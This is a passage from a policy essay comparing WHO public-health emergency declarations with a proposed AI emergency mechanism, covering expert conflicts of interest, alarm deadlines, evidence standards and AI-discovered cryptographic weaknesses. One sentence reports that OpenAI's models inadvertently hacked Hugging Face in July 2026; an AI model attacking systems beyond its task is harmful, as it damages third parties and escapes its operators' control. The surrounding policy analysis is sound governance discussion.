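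Disclosure alone would probably not be enough for a panel on advanced AI. Many people who understand the newest models work for or own shares in the companies that make them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September both companies were aiming for potentially record-breaking share sales. A panel's finding could change the value of an expert's shares by far more than the consultancies of under $10,000 that one H1N1 committee member declared.

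Experts may also depend on AI companies for access to models. An evaluator who publishes a conclusion the company dislikes may lose permission to do the next study, even if the company has never paid for the work. A panel should therefore ask its members about access as well as money.

It could then hear company scientists as witnesses, much as a WHO committee hears the affected state, and leave the conclusions to people with no shares in the company or its rivals. Excluding shareholders would be practical for a question such as the lattice attack, which academics could assess from published papers, but harder for a question about how fast a company's own research is accelerating, because few outsiders have studied the internal data.

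### Acting before a panel can meet

The early Ebola declaration of 2026 caused little trouble because the Congo and Uganda agreed to it and the committee endorsed it two days later. An official dealing with AI may have a stronger need to act before a committee meets, because software can attack many networks within hours, and even the WHO's first committee needed up to two days to assemble. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

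The WHO's rule that the affected governments must agree would need to change. If an AI law gave the company the equivalent right, a company that wanted to hide a problem could force the official to wait for the panel. The official should be able to act without the company's agreement, but the action should expire after a few days unless the panel meets and publishes its view. Members might still hesitate to contradict an alarm that the public had already heard. Publishing the vote count would at least show whether any of them disagreed with the official.

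For the fastest incidents, any declaration would come too late to stop the initial harm. The company running the system would have to stop it, under rules agreed in advance. A declaration could still warn other organisations to check their networks and other companies to test similar models.

The cryptographic findings emerged much more slowly. The two companies made them over "recent months", and no attack was under way when they announced them. If the companies had involved a panel of experts with security clearances early enough, the panel could have met several times before the NSA's warning without delaying it.

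### How long should an alarm last?

The 35 renewals of the US opioid emergency suggest that a deadline does little by itself. The WHO's three-month limit on temporary recommendations is a better model because the Director-General must ask for outside advice before each renewal.

A 90-day limit on an emergency would suit a danger that comes from one model, since the company might retrain or withdraw the model within weeks. It would suit broken cryptography less well, because the danger lasts until people stop using the affected systems. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to new cryptography, but set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move by mid-2027. An official would have to renew a 90-day emergency more than 30 times to reach 2035, almost as many times as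 secretaries have renewed the opioid emergency.

The WHO's standing recommendations are a better model for a slow repair like this. An AI official could declare an emergency for the first few months, when organisations need to find out which of their systems are at risk, then end it and issue longer-term advice with an end date.

### What the label should set off

The vaccine contracts of 2009 showed the danger of attaching large payments to a scientific finding. A PHEIC has much lighter legal consequences, but fear of border closures still made the Ebola committee reluctant to support one in 2019. Keeping the consequences of a declaration light therefore depends partly on people the WHO does not control.

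An AI official would have the same difficulty. Caputo and colleagues reported that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply in December 2026, though nobody had declared an emergency. A panel whose findings could move markets in this way would come under pressure whatever the findings' legal effect.

Lawmakers can at least avoid adding to that pressure. If a finding of danger automatically stopped a company from training its next model, the company would probably challenge the finding, and cautious experts might ask for more proof than the definition required. Lawmakers could give officials the power to block training, as Amodei proposes, but require a separate decision to use it, with its own standard of evidence and right of appeal.

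A declaration with no consequences could be too weak. Most governments did little in the month after the COVID-19 declaration. But an AI declaration could require the companies concerned to preserve their records, let outside evaluators see the relevant model, and tell other developers which tests to run. These duties could take effect without waiting for 196 states to cooperate. They would cost much less than a ban and would improve the evidence for any later decision.

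### Evidence without a laboratory test

Governments sometimes hide outbreaks, but foreign laboratories can still detect them by testing infected people who cross borders. An AI model that a company uses only internally may leave no comparable evidence outside the company. An emergency official would therefore need legal powers to demand information, and employees would need protected ways to report problems.

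Even with full access, officials would lack an agreed test for most AI dangers. In May 2026 a second laboratory test was enough to correct the WHO's report of an Ebola case in Kinshasa. No such test could settle whether Anthropic's research had accelerated enough to meet the company's threshold, because the answer could depend on how the acceleration was measured.

Cryptography is one of the areas where AI findings are easiest to confirm. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains this for attacks that the company announced in July. One was a full attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Anyone with the code could run it for a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the secret keys. A smaller improvement in attacks on AES, a common encryption standard, was harder to check. Software can verify a formal proof, but human experts may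 have to check that it proves the theorem that matters.

For dangers with no such test, officials could instead ask whether harm is plausible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses this standard. In the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated explanation classes the July findings as a "hazard" because they could plausibly lead to harm, although none had occurred. Plausible harm is a sensible reason to watch a system closely, but it would be a poor test for an emergency because almost any very capable model could meet it.

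An AI emergency law would probably need different evidence for different dangers. For a cyberattack, it could require a working demonstration that a second team has repeated. For a loss of control, it could require logs showing what the model did and an outside expert's account of how the company's safeguards failed. Forecasts of faster research would still depend on judgement, so it would be especially useful to publish the experts' disagreements about them.

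### When the maker can act

A company can change or withdraw an AI system, which no one can do with a virus. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. If a danger comes from one company's model, an official should therefore usually go to the company before warning the public.

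Withdrawing a model does not always remove the danger. If a company has published the model's weights, other people may already have copies. Even if it has not, another developer's model may be able to do the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in current cryptography, which suggests that others could find them too. In their joint statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had an interest in quoting her, since they do that research, but their separate discoveries support her point.

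### Does the comparison with health mislead?

A critic could reasonably object that governments should treat AI as a product, as they do medicines and aircraft. The WHO can only advise states on how to respond to a virus, but a government can inspect an AI company, demand tests before a model is released and forbid its use. On this view, a country that copied the PHEIC might spend years designing a warning system when it needed inspectors who could prevent the danger. Unlike a warning about a virus, a public warning about AI can also help attackers. The NSA's advisory revealed that a weakness existed, and Valsorda's reading of it suggested where to look.

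The health record gives the critic more support. Researchers have not shown that declarations change the course of epidemics, and even the early Ebola declaration of 2026 did not prevent a very large epidemic. A government that copied the procedure could appoint an official, set up a committee and adopt a definition without gaining any more control over AI.

The objection is right when only the company that made a dangerous model has it. An inspector who can order the company to stop would be much more useful than an official who can only raise an alarm. Regular testing might also find the problem before anyone needed to declare an emergency.

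This argument is less convincing once the danger is beyond the maker's control. No order to Anthropic or OpenAI could repair the weak cryptography in banks, hospitals and phones around the world. Thousands of organisations had to act on a warning whose evidence they could not see. Attackers might learn something from the warning, but without it defenders would have had no reason to hurry. The WHO has long experience of asking many governments to act on incomplete evidence, and its mistakes are relevant even if a declaration's effect on disease is uncertain.

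Like the WHO, inspectors would need expert advice on uncertain evidence, and somebody would have to make the decision when the experts disagreed. Publishing the advice and disclosing interests would help outsiders judge those decisions, whether they led to a public alarm or a private order.

But the power to declare an emergency can't replace inspection. The NSA's warning in December relied on two companies choosing to look for weaknesses and report what they found. If they had kept quiet, an official with that power might not have known of any reason to use it.
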